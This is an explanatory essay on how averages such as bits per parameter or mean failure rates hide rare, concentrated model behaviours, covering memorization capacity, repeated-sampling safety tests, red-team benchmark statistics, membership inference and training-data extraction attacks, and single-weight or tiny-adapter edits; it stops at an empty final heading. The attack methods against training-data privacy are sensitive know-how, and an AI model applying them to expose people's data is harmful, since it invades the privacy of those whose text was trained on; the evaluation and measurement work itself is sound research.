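# Why average-case capacity arguments mislead about rare model behaviors

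## What an average can and cannot bound

An average-case capacity argument uses a total or an average over many cases to infer what an AI model can do in a particular case. People argue this way about how much of its training text a language model can recite, and about how often a model in public use will misbehave. They divide a total by a count (bits of storage by training examples, harmful replies by conversations) and apply the result to every case. The division is usually correct, but it may not determine what happens in the tail, the small fraction of examples, inputs or conversations with the most extreme values. The behavior at issue often occurs mainly in the tail.

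### Bits, entropy and memorization

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and writes by drawing from them. Its behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Developers train the model on a collection of passages, called training examples, and each training step shifts the parameters slightly to make the passages used in that step more probable. Some of the information the parameters store this way is general, such as grammar or arithmetic. Memorization is the information they store about a specific example beyond what general knowledge of such text would give.

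The unit of information is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or three bits. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a likely outcome carries little information and an unlikely one carries a lot. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits per toss, even though a toss that lands tails carries about 6.6 bits.

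*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by how much shorter a passage's encoding becomes when the trained model is available in addition to a reference model, which stands for general knowledge. A model that gives a passage probability p can be used to encode it in about log₂(1/p) bits. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 1 in 2⁵⁰, the trained model has memorized 150 bits of it. A multiplication in the training data adds nothing to the count if the reference model can also work it out. Capacity is the largest total a model can memorize by this measure, over all possible training data.

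### The argument from storage

With these terms the best-known average-case capacity argument runs as follows.

1. The model can store at most C bits about its training data.
2. Training used N examples.
3. The model therefore holds at most C/N bits per example.
4. Reproducing an example takes far more than C/N bits, so the model cannot reproduce any of them.

Realistic figures make the conclusion look safe. At roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (word pieces) has an average capacity of about 1/500 of a bit per token, which is too little to store a sentence.

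The last step, however, needs a premise that the argument leaves out: that the model spreads its storage evenly. Nothing about the total or the count supports it. Write mᵢ for the number of bits that the model has memorized about example i, a quantity that is never negative. From the ceiling on the total, m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N ≤ C, three further limits follow:

- The mean of the mᵢ is at most C/N.
- For any threshold t, at most C/t examples can hold t bits or more.
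- The largest single mᵢ is at most C.

The limit on the number of examples is a form of Markov's inequality. If k examples hold at least t bits each, together they hold at least kt bits, and kt cannot exceed C. By the same reasoning, no more than a tenth of a population can have at least ten times the average income. No tighter limit holds for every distribution, because for any threshold some distribution reaches this one exactly. A tighter limit on individual examples therefore requires information about the distribution besides its mean.

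Suppose a toy model with a capacity of 1,000 bits is trained on 1,000 random strings, each 100 bits long. It can memorize an average of at most 1 bit per string, and it can reach that average in very different ways.

| How the model uses its 1,000 bits | Mean per string | Largest amount for one string | Strings it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit on each of 1,000 strings | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
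| 50 bits on each of 20 strings | 1 bit | 50 bits | 0 |
| 100 bits on each of 10 strings | 1 bit | 100 bits | 10 |

One bit about a 100-bit string only improves the odds of guessing it from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹, while 100 bits can specify the whole string. The capacity figure establishes that the model can hold at most 10 of the 1,000 strings complete. That limit is useful to someone who wants to know whether the model could replace the dataset, but it doesn't help someone whose own string is among the 10.

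English text is predictable and carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a page of 2,000 characters takes about 2,000 bits to specify, rather than the 16,000 it occupies in an ordinary file. A model that already knows the language and the subject needs even fewer. The comparison in step 4 should therefore use this compressed length, which allows for a larger number of complete passages than file sizes suggest.

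An average over examples can also mislead when the training data repeats passages. Morris and colleagues prove that the bits memorized about individual examples sum to no more than the bits memorized about the whole dataset, which cannot exceed the entropy of the trained model. Their proof of this ceiling assumes that the examples are independent draws. If one passage occurs a hundred times in the data, a single stored copy serves all hundred occurrences, but a sum over examples counts the same bits a hundred times. The ceiling then applies to distinct content, so dividing it by the raw number of examples understates the capacity available for each distinct passage.

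Memorization is sometimes spread almost evenly across the training data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, the models' compression of individual strings followed a narrow bell curve. On ordinary text, compression varied much more, and the models memorized a few passages unusually strongly. Accordingly, they limit one of their main conclusions to the average, predicting that for most modern models nobody can reliably tell whether "the average datapoint" was in the training data.

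### The argument from failure rates

Similarly, a tester might send a model a set of prompts, find that 1% of the replies are harmful, and conclude that users will rarely encounter harm and that the risk is small. The tester has assumed, without saying so, that the prompts are about equally likely to produce a failure, that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, and that harm is proportional to frequency.

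Take likeness first. Because a model draws its replies at random, a fixed prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows a given behavior. Imagine two models and a list of 1,000 prompts. In the diffuse model every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1%. In the concentrated model 10 of the prompts fail every time and the other 990 never do. Both have a mean failure rate of 1%, and a test with one reply per prompt will find about 10 failures in either. Repetition separates them. A prompt with elicitation probability p fails at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives these shares:

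| Tries per prompt | Diffuse model: prompts that have failed at least once | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

After 100 tries per prompt, each model has produced about 1,000 failures in 100,000 replies. The diffuse model's failures are spread over about 630 prompts, mostly one or two per prompt, while the concentrated model's all come from 10 prompts that fail 100 times each. A developer could eliminate the concentrated model's failures by blocking those 10 prompts, but no list of blocked prompts would help much with the diffuse model. By Markov's inequality, a mean failure rate of 1% allows at most 2% of prompts to fail half the time or more, and at most 1% to fail every time, so the concentrated model's failures are as uneven as its mean allows.

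A single reply per prompt cannot reveal any of this. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out, it makes each prompt's measured failure rate either 0 or 1. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risky requests, to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five replies per prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run, and had another language model judge each reply. The last two rows of the table apply the formula above to the failure rates they found.

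| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 tries per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 tries per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |
| Expected at 150 tries if all prompts were alike | 5,694 | about 3,500 |
| Expected at any depth if prompts failed always or never | about 430 | about 36 |

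The mean hardly moved while the number of prompts known to fail doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. Both models lie between the extremes, much closer to the concentrated one. The exact counts should be treated with some caution because the automated judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200 replies, and one mistaken verdict in 150 replies is enough to mark a harmless prompt as a failure. The experiments also used a low temperature, which makes a model's replies less random, so repeated replies to one prompt are more alike. Even with these caveats, the assumption that prompts are interchangeable does not hold.

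The premise about deployment matters most when failures are concentrated. Suppose users start sending the 10 bad prompts ten times as often as the rest. The diffuse model still fails 1% of the time, as it would under any mix of these prompts. The concentrated model's failure rate rises to about 9%, or to 100% for an attacker who finds one of the 10 and sends nothing else. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes this as a general hazard of training: a model can do well on average over its training distribution and still behave very badly on rare inputs, which become much more common when the distribution shifts, especially if an adversary chooses the shift.

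In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a case where all the harm lies in a set of inputs that the test almost never draws but deployment almost always does. A perfect test score then puts no upper limit on harm in deployment, unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two distributions. Kaur also compared two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, though, and Kaur notes that such benchmarks could still be close to what attackers send.

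A failure rate need not be proportional to harm, because it counts a rude reply and a working recipe for a poison as one failure each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how to certify AI agents that work through a sequence of tasks, makes explicit that a record without failures bounds the total risk only once the tester has a model of how harmful failures are. The severity of harm also changes how much testing is enough. In Kaur's calculation, a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator should require 915 prompts without a failure. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the requirement rises to 9,204.

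### Zero failures and expected counts

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a test would find no failures at most 5% of the time.

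Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating 3/n as an estimate, when it is a ceiling, can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule also applies to AI. If a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Kaur's exact calculation puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies at 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur considers this informative, unlike critics who consider such benchmarks close to worthless, though it is a weaker claim than "no harmful outputs".

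The bound depends heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose a tester collects 520 replies by sending 52 prompts ten times each. If the model is diffuse, with a 1% chance of failure on every prompt, the test has about a 0.5% chance of finding no failures. If it is concentrated, with 1% of all possible prompts always failing, the ten replies to a prompt either all pass or all fail, and the test has a 59% chance of finding no failures. The tester then effectively has 52 trials, so the bound is closer to 6% than to 0.6%. Benchmarks written from templates have a milder version of this problem. Kaur works through a case with 25 related prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, in which 100 prompts provide roughly as much information as 29 independent ones.

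Readers cannot always make the correction from published figures. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply worse than a fixed refusal, but it had sampled five replies per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were bad. Readers therefore know the share of prompts that can fail but cannot calculate the share of replies that do, which is what users would experience.

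The expected number of failures in deployment is the failure rate there times the volume of use. A clean run on AdvBench is compatible with a rate of one in 174, or about 5,700 expected failures per million replies. This calculation doesn't require failures to be independent and gives the same expected count for the diffuse model and the concentrated one, so the average is the right tool for estimating totals. Independence matters again when estimating the chance of at least one failure or the number of different users who will encounter one.

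### Heavy tails

The more unequal the cases are, the less you can infer about any one of them from their average. A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few extreme cases hold a large share of the total. (Mathematicians usually define it more precisely, as a distribution in which the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than an exponential.) Wealth is heavy-tailed, since the richest person in a crowd of a thousand may own more than everyone else combined. The tallest adult in the same crowd adds almost nothing to the combined height, so adult height is not heavy-tailed.

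Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the tail of a distribution can by itself determine how an average changes. Earlier researchers had given language models many attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. As the number of attempts k grew, the average success rate approached 100% slowly, with its negative logarithm shrinking like a power of k. Yet for a single problem with probability p of success on each attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on 128 problems. They then proved that, under mild conditions, the slow average arises exactly when enough problems have success probabilities close to zero, where the density of those probabilities follows a power law.

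Suppose a model solves each of 90 problems on half of its attempts and each of 10 harder problems on one attempt in a thousand. The hard problems account for 18% of the expected failures on the first attempt. After ten attempts, they make up 99% of the problems expected to remain unsolved, and from then on the average failure rate depends almost entirely on them.

Heavy tails also make averages hard to measure. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 does 10,000 units of harm and the rest do none, so the true mean is 1 unit per conversation. About 90% of samples of 1,000 conversations will include no harmful ones and have a mean of 0. The other samples will have a mean of 10 or more.

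## The measurement of 3.6 bits per parameter

The ceiling in the storage argument comes from *How much can language models memorize?*, which Morris and colleagues presented in a talk at ICML 2026. The paper estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained small models on data whose information content they knew exactly, and added data until the models stored no more.

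### Filling a model with random strings

Entropy describes a distribution, so it cannot measure the information in one particular passage. Morris and colleagues therefore start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Write K(x | r) for the length of the shortest program that outputs passage x with the help of the reference model r, and K(x | r, m) for the length when the trained model m is available too. The trained model has then memorized

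K(x | r) − K(x | r, m)

bits of the passage. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so in practice Morris and colleagues use the code lengths that the models provide. With both models at hand, the encoder uses whichever gives the passage the higher probability, so the memorized amount never falls below zero.

For ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English. Random strings avoid this problem. Each string consists of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and the string carries 704. Knowing one string doesn't help predict another, so if a trained model encodes a string in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored information about that string.

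Morris and colleagues trained models of each size on larger and larger sets of strings and added up the bits saved on each string. The total grows with the data until the model is full, then levels off at the model's measured capacity. An idealized model with 1 million parameters and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter would behave as follows.

| Random strings in the training data | Bits in the data | Bits stored | Mean per string |
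|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 million | 0.7 million | 704 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 704 |
| 20,000 | 14.1 million | 3.6 million | 180 |
| 100,000 | 70.4 million | 3.6 million | 36 |

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found the same plateau with the same method in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits when the strings contained 1.4 million bits, the same amount when they contained 2.9 million, and 653,000 when they contained 5.8 million.

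In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the plateau rose in proportion to the number of parameters. Models with 16-bit parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83. Doubling the memory raised the capacity by only 9%, so most of the additional bits stored no information about the training data.

The plateau measures how much information training stored in the parameters, which may be less than they could hold. The only absolute limit is the number of bits in each parameter, which is 16 for a 16-bit parameter. Longer training raises the measured value. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters on random strings, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, by which point each doubling of the training time added only a few percent. The 3.6 figure is therefore a good estimate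 of practical capacity, but it is unlikely to be a universal constant.

### The ceiling on the total

A short proof shows that per-example memorization, summed over all examples, cannot exceed the model's information content. Throughout the proof, the reference model is given, X₁, …, X_N are the examples, X is the whole dataset, and M is the trained model.

1. The examples are independent, so the entropy of the dataset is the sum of the entropies of the examples.
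2. For someone who knows M, the examples may no longer be independent. The remaining entropy of the dataset is therefore at most the sum of the remaining entropies of the examples.
3. The information that M holds about something is the entropy before M is known minus the entropy afterwards. By steps 1 and 2, M holds at least as much information about the dataset as it holds about the examples added together.
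4. M cannot hold more information about the dataset than its own entropy, H(M).

In symbols, with I for the information that one thing holds about another:

I(X₁; M) + … + I(X_N; M) ≤ I(X; M) ≤ H(M)

The first inequality can be strict. For example, a model that stores only whether two coin tosses matched holds one bit of information about the pair but none about either toss alone.

The proof allows a single term to make up almost all of the sum. Random strings are stored evenly because they are all equally hard to learn. Ordinary text varies in difficulty, so it may be stored unevenly even though the proposition still applies to it.

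### Why other measurements give other figures

A year before the first version of that work, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) concluded in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They trained models from scratch on generated biographies of invented people, each with a name and attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. One person's attributes, excluding the name, carry about 47.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated was more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

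Two later studies report other figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could recall every fact in a random set, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to data with random labels.

| Measured by | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
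|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit numbers | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit numbers | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, adapters on the same model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | about 1 |
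| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled correctly | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter comes from what the researchers count. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which the model shortens a string's encoding, including partial knowledge of strings it could never recite. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the information in names and attributes, although their models also used storage to learn the wording of the sentences around those facts. The measured capacity was slightly lower when each person had a single fixed biography instead of many rewordings, and they attribute the loss to memorized sentence structure. Their figure is also for usable knowledge, since a model could answer questions about the people in the biographies after a little further training.

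Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Basareh and colleagues used facts without sentences and still measured about 2 bits per parameter. However, they required perfect recall, and a model stores the most information only when it has more data than it can learn completely. An adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on a 0.5-billion-parameter model shows the size of this effect. It stored 93% of the information in 1,600 strings, or about 1.9 bits per parameter, and 54% of the information in 3,200 strings, or 2.2 bits per parameter.

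Basareh and colleagues also criticize earlier researchers for tuning and training their models too little, and report that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width (the length of the lists of numbers it computes with). This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter because the exponential result leaves out the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every entity in the data. Their largest dataset contains about 700,000 bits, and the smallest model that memorized it had 4,617 parameters outside the table. Storing the dataset in those parameters alone would take about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. The table contained 99% of the parameters, and counting all of them gives the usual figure of about 2 bits per parameter.

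A model's capacity also differs from what it stores in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much worthless text, and the amount their models stored about the useful facts, each seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, it fell only by a factor of 2. Adding one token to each useful passage thus increased storage of the same facts about tenfold, with the same number of parameters. Tan and colleagues found an even larger difference between two training methods, which they used to train the same adapter on records containing planted two-digit secrets. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, stored 92% of the bits in the secrets. A form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own correct answers stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret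 and so never earned a reward for one.

### Bits per token and bits per book

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model from the storage argument holds 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. A 100,000-token book would get about 190 bits, enough for only a few lines of English text.

To recite the book, a model needs enough information to specify each token given the ones before it. Assume this takes 3 bits per token on average for a model that already predicts the language well. The book then needs 300,000 bits, which is more than 1,500 times its even share but only about 1/96,000 of the capacity. Both comparisons use the same 3.6 bits per parameter. The model could store the book and keep almost all of its capacity for everything else, even though the comparison with the even share makes recitation look impossible.

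The conclusion does not depend much on the number of bits per parameter. At 0.78 bits, the lowest figure in the table above, the model has room for about 21,000 such books, and at 3.95 bits, about 105,000. Even the absolute limit of 16 bits raises the number only to about 427,000. This matters because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400.

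By the same calculation, at 3.6 bits per parameter the model can hold at most 96,000 books, which contain 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.064% of the training text. If most of that text is distinct and about as hard to predict as the book, the model cannot store more than a tiny fraction of it verbatim. The real fraction should be smaller, because grammar, arithmetic and other general knowledge also occupy parameters. This is an argument against the claim that a language model is a compressed copy of its training set, but not against the claim that it contains one particular novel.

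### Ordinary text and its most memorized sequences

Morris and colleagues next trained models on ordinary web text, cut into sequences of 64 tokens. They removed all duplicates, including those created by the cutting. As with the random strings, the models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. After that, they memorized specific sequences less and generalized better.

They then tested extraction by giving a model the beginning of a training sequence and checking whether it produced the rest. Models trained on very small datasets could complete almost all their training sequences. With more data, the success rate fell until it matched the rate on text the models had never seen. It stayed above zero because some continuations are easy to guess, such as the next items in a numbered list. For large deduplicated datasets, Morris and colleagues attribute successful extraction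 to general knowledge.

This finding is about the extraction rate over the whole dataset, which can hide exceptions. If a model has memorized one sequence in 100,000 completely, its extraction rate rises by a thousandth of a percentage point, too little to see on a graph. Perfect deduplication also removes repeated passages, which models memorize most readily. Real training sets keep many of them, and researchers have extracted long stretches of some books from models in public use.

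Morris and colleagues did find exceptions when they ranked the training sequences by memorized bits. The top sequences contained very rare tokens. In a model trained on mostly English text, all but three of the twenty most memorized sequences included words in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could regenerate one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. By the average-case argument, it should not have been able to do this for any sequence, because it had received more data than it could hold.

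### How to score membership inference

Membership inference requires much less stored information than recitation, since a small increase in a passage's probability may show that the model has seen it. Morris and colleagues tested the simplest attack, which classifies a passage as a member of the training data if the model gives it a high probability (a low loss). The attack's success depended on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the dataset. They fitted a curve to results from small models, and it predicted the results for models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters to within about 1.5 percentage points. They used this curve to predict that membership inference fails on the average example in most modern models, because the datasets are enormous relative to the models' capacity.

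The choice of attack and the use of an average both limit this prediction. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, illustrate the second problem with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Their average accuracy is the same, but A completely exposes some people while B is useless. They write that "privacy is not an average case metric" and recommend fixing a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members) and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that it correctly identifies).

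By this standard the simple attack does very badly. Carlini and colleagues used it on an image classifier, where its overall accuracy was 60%. But it was right only 48% of the time about the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, and right every time about the 1% it rated least likely. Some images are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. Carlini and colleagues instead propose the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the model's loss on an example with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the example and some without. At low false-positive rates, it identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

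Many researchers still summarize an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. The AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including rates too high to support an accusation of membership.

Attacks without reference models often remain close to guessing even on newer tests. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used text that a model had trained on before a certain point as members and text scheduled for later in training as non-members, so both groups came from the same source. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught 0.6% to 2.5% of members, while guessing would catch 1%.

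*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) obtained better results with 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data. The best average AUC was 0.68, though curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than web pages or scientific papers. Wang and colleagues warn that filtering non-members for overlap with the training data, as *OLMo-Detect* did, can make the two groups differ in ways unrelated to membership. But a classifier given only the words of the texts, without access to the model, scored 0.50, which makes it less likely that such differences explain the results.

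Training reference models helps the attack but takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them to run LiRA on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The highest AUC was just below 0.7 for models trained once on the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for their size. It reached 0.797 for a model trained on its data ten times. The attack's success also varied between examples and was generally higher for longer texts and those seen late in training.

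Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most exact test so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the same data in the same order, but inserted documents at chosen places. They paired similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to insert and which to hold out. They then compared the retrained model with the published one, which had not seen the insertions and was a better reference than any real attacker could have. For 4,832 documents that the model had seen once, this comparison gave an AUC of 0.767 and caught 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%.

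If an investigator used this attack to screen 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data, it would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 990. The AUC does not show this. A refined score raised the share of training documents caught to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each kind of text raised it to 31.4%. Repetition made more difference than either refinement. For scientific papers that the model had seen between four and eight times, the attack began to catch most of those in the training data.

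Pooling evidence also works well, because the investigator needs an average here. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs of documents give an 80% chance of detecting that a model has trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. The owner of an archive can therefore often establish that a developer used it, even when the evidence about any single document is inconclusive. The calculation assumes that the owner has comparable documents from outside the training data and a reference model close to the original.

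Their measurements also directly test the assumption that storage is even. Seeing a document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.032 bits per token, after subtracting the change in its held-out partner. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens can store an average of 0.0009 bits per token, so the inserted documents received about 35 times the even share. This is probably partly because they were inserted in the final stage of training. The effect of documents inserted early in that stage had faded to about a fifth of its peak by the end. Even so, a document of 5,400 tokens, about the average length of the insertions, would gain only about 170 bits, while reciting it at 3 bits per token would take about 16,000.

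Attackers have more success against fine-tuned models (those trained further on a smaller, specialized dataset). *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets for its new attack, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier one. On one dataset, the new attack identified 19.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than twice as many as any competing attack.

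An attacker can have good evidence that a model was trained on an example even when the model is very unlikely to recite it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were. They tried to extract each one by giving the model the first 50 tokens and measuring the probability of the next 50. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the most exposed member.

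## Small changes to a model's weights that change its behavior widely

Researchers have found that deleting a single parameter or training a very small addition to a model can change its behavior widely. An average capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter therefore doesn't show that changing a few of a model's billions of parameters will change its behavior only slightly. That inference wrongly assumes that each parameter accounts for a similar share of the model's behavior.

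### Deleting one weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. For comparison, they restored that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the first. They measured the model's accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity, which is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step.

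| Llama-7B | Original | One weight removed | 7,000 others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 |
| Average accuracy, seven tests | 70.1% | 35.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy at guessing a passage's last word | 73.5% | 0.5% | 69.9% |

Accuracy falls effectively to zero only on the last-word test, although the paper's introduction says this of the average across all seven tests. The other six are multiple-choice, so blind guessing on all seven would average about 29%.

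The deleted weight, which Yu and colleagues call a super weight, is in an early layer. It amplifies a value that is already large, and later layers carry the result forward almost unchanged. One effect is to make very common words less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model continues with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the large value but not the weight, the model regained a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the value explains only part of the weight's effect.

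The super weight in Llama-7B is a single 16-bit parameter, which is too small to store the model's command of English. It helps set a value that the rest of the network depends on. Deleting the weight therefore shows how much the network depends on it, not how much information it stores.

Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights of the relevant type, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But this second test may have removed the wrong weights, because Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for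 spikes in the model's internal values and had shown that most large weights are dispensable.

Better evidence of a limit comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several of these models for spikes and zeroed the weights responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. However, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of whole experts are critical to many open models of this type.

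Important weights are not necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once. They used the same learning rate throughout, so a lower rate for the large weights might have done less damage. An adapter that changed whole matrices reached 67%.

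### How few numbers an adapter contains

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each matrix converts one list of numbers, representing the text so far, into another. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds to it a second matrix of the same size, built from far fewer numbers. The simplest kind, a rank-one adapter, uses one column b and one row a, and changes the entry in row i and column j by bᵢ × aⱼ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, one for every 2,048 entries, yet it can change every entry. A rank-r adapter adds up r such products and has r times as many numbers.

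A rank-one adapter uses the row a to compute a single number, which measures how closely the incoming list matches one pattern. It then adds the column b, scaled by that number, to the output. The adapter can change the output along only one direction, but it can do so at every token of every conversation.

*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, from 175 billion to about 17.5 million, and performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. Rank-one adapters on all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still need about 3 million numbers. TinyLoRA, a newer method, needs far fewer. It changes a matrix W by

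ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W itself, and the P's are small tables of random numbers that stay fixed. Training sets only the v's, and every matrix in the model can share the same ones. The whole edit can then consist of a dozen numbers, or even one. Someone who has the original model and the random tables needs only those numbers to reconstruct it.

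### Thirteen trained numbers

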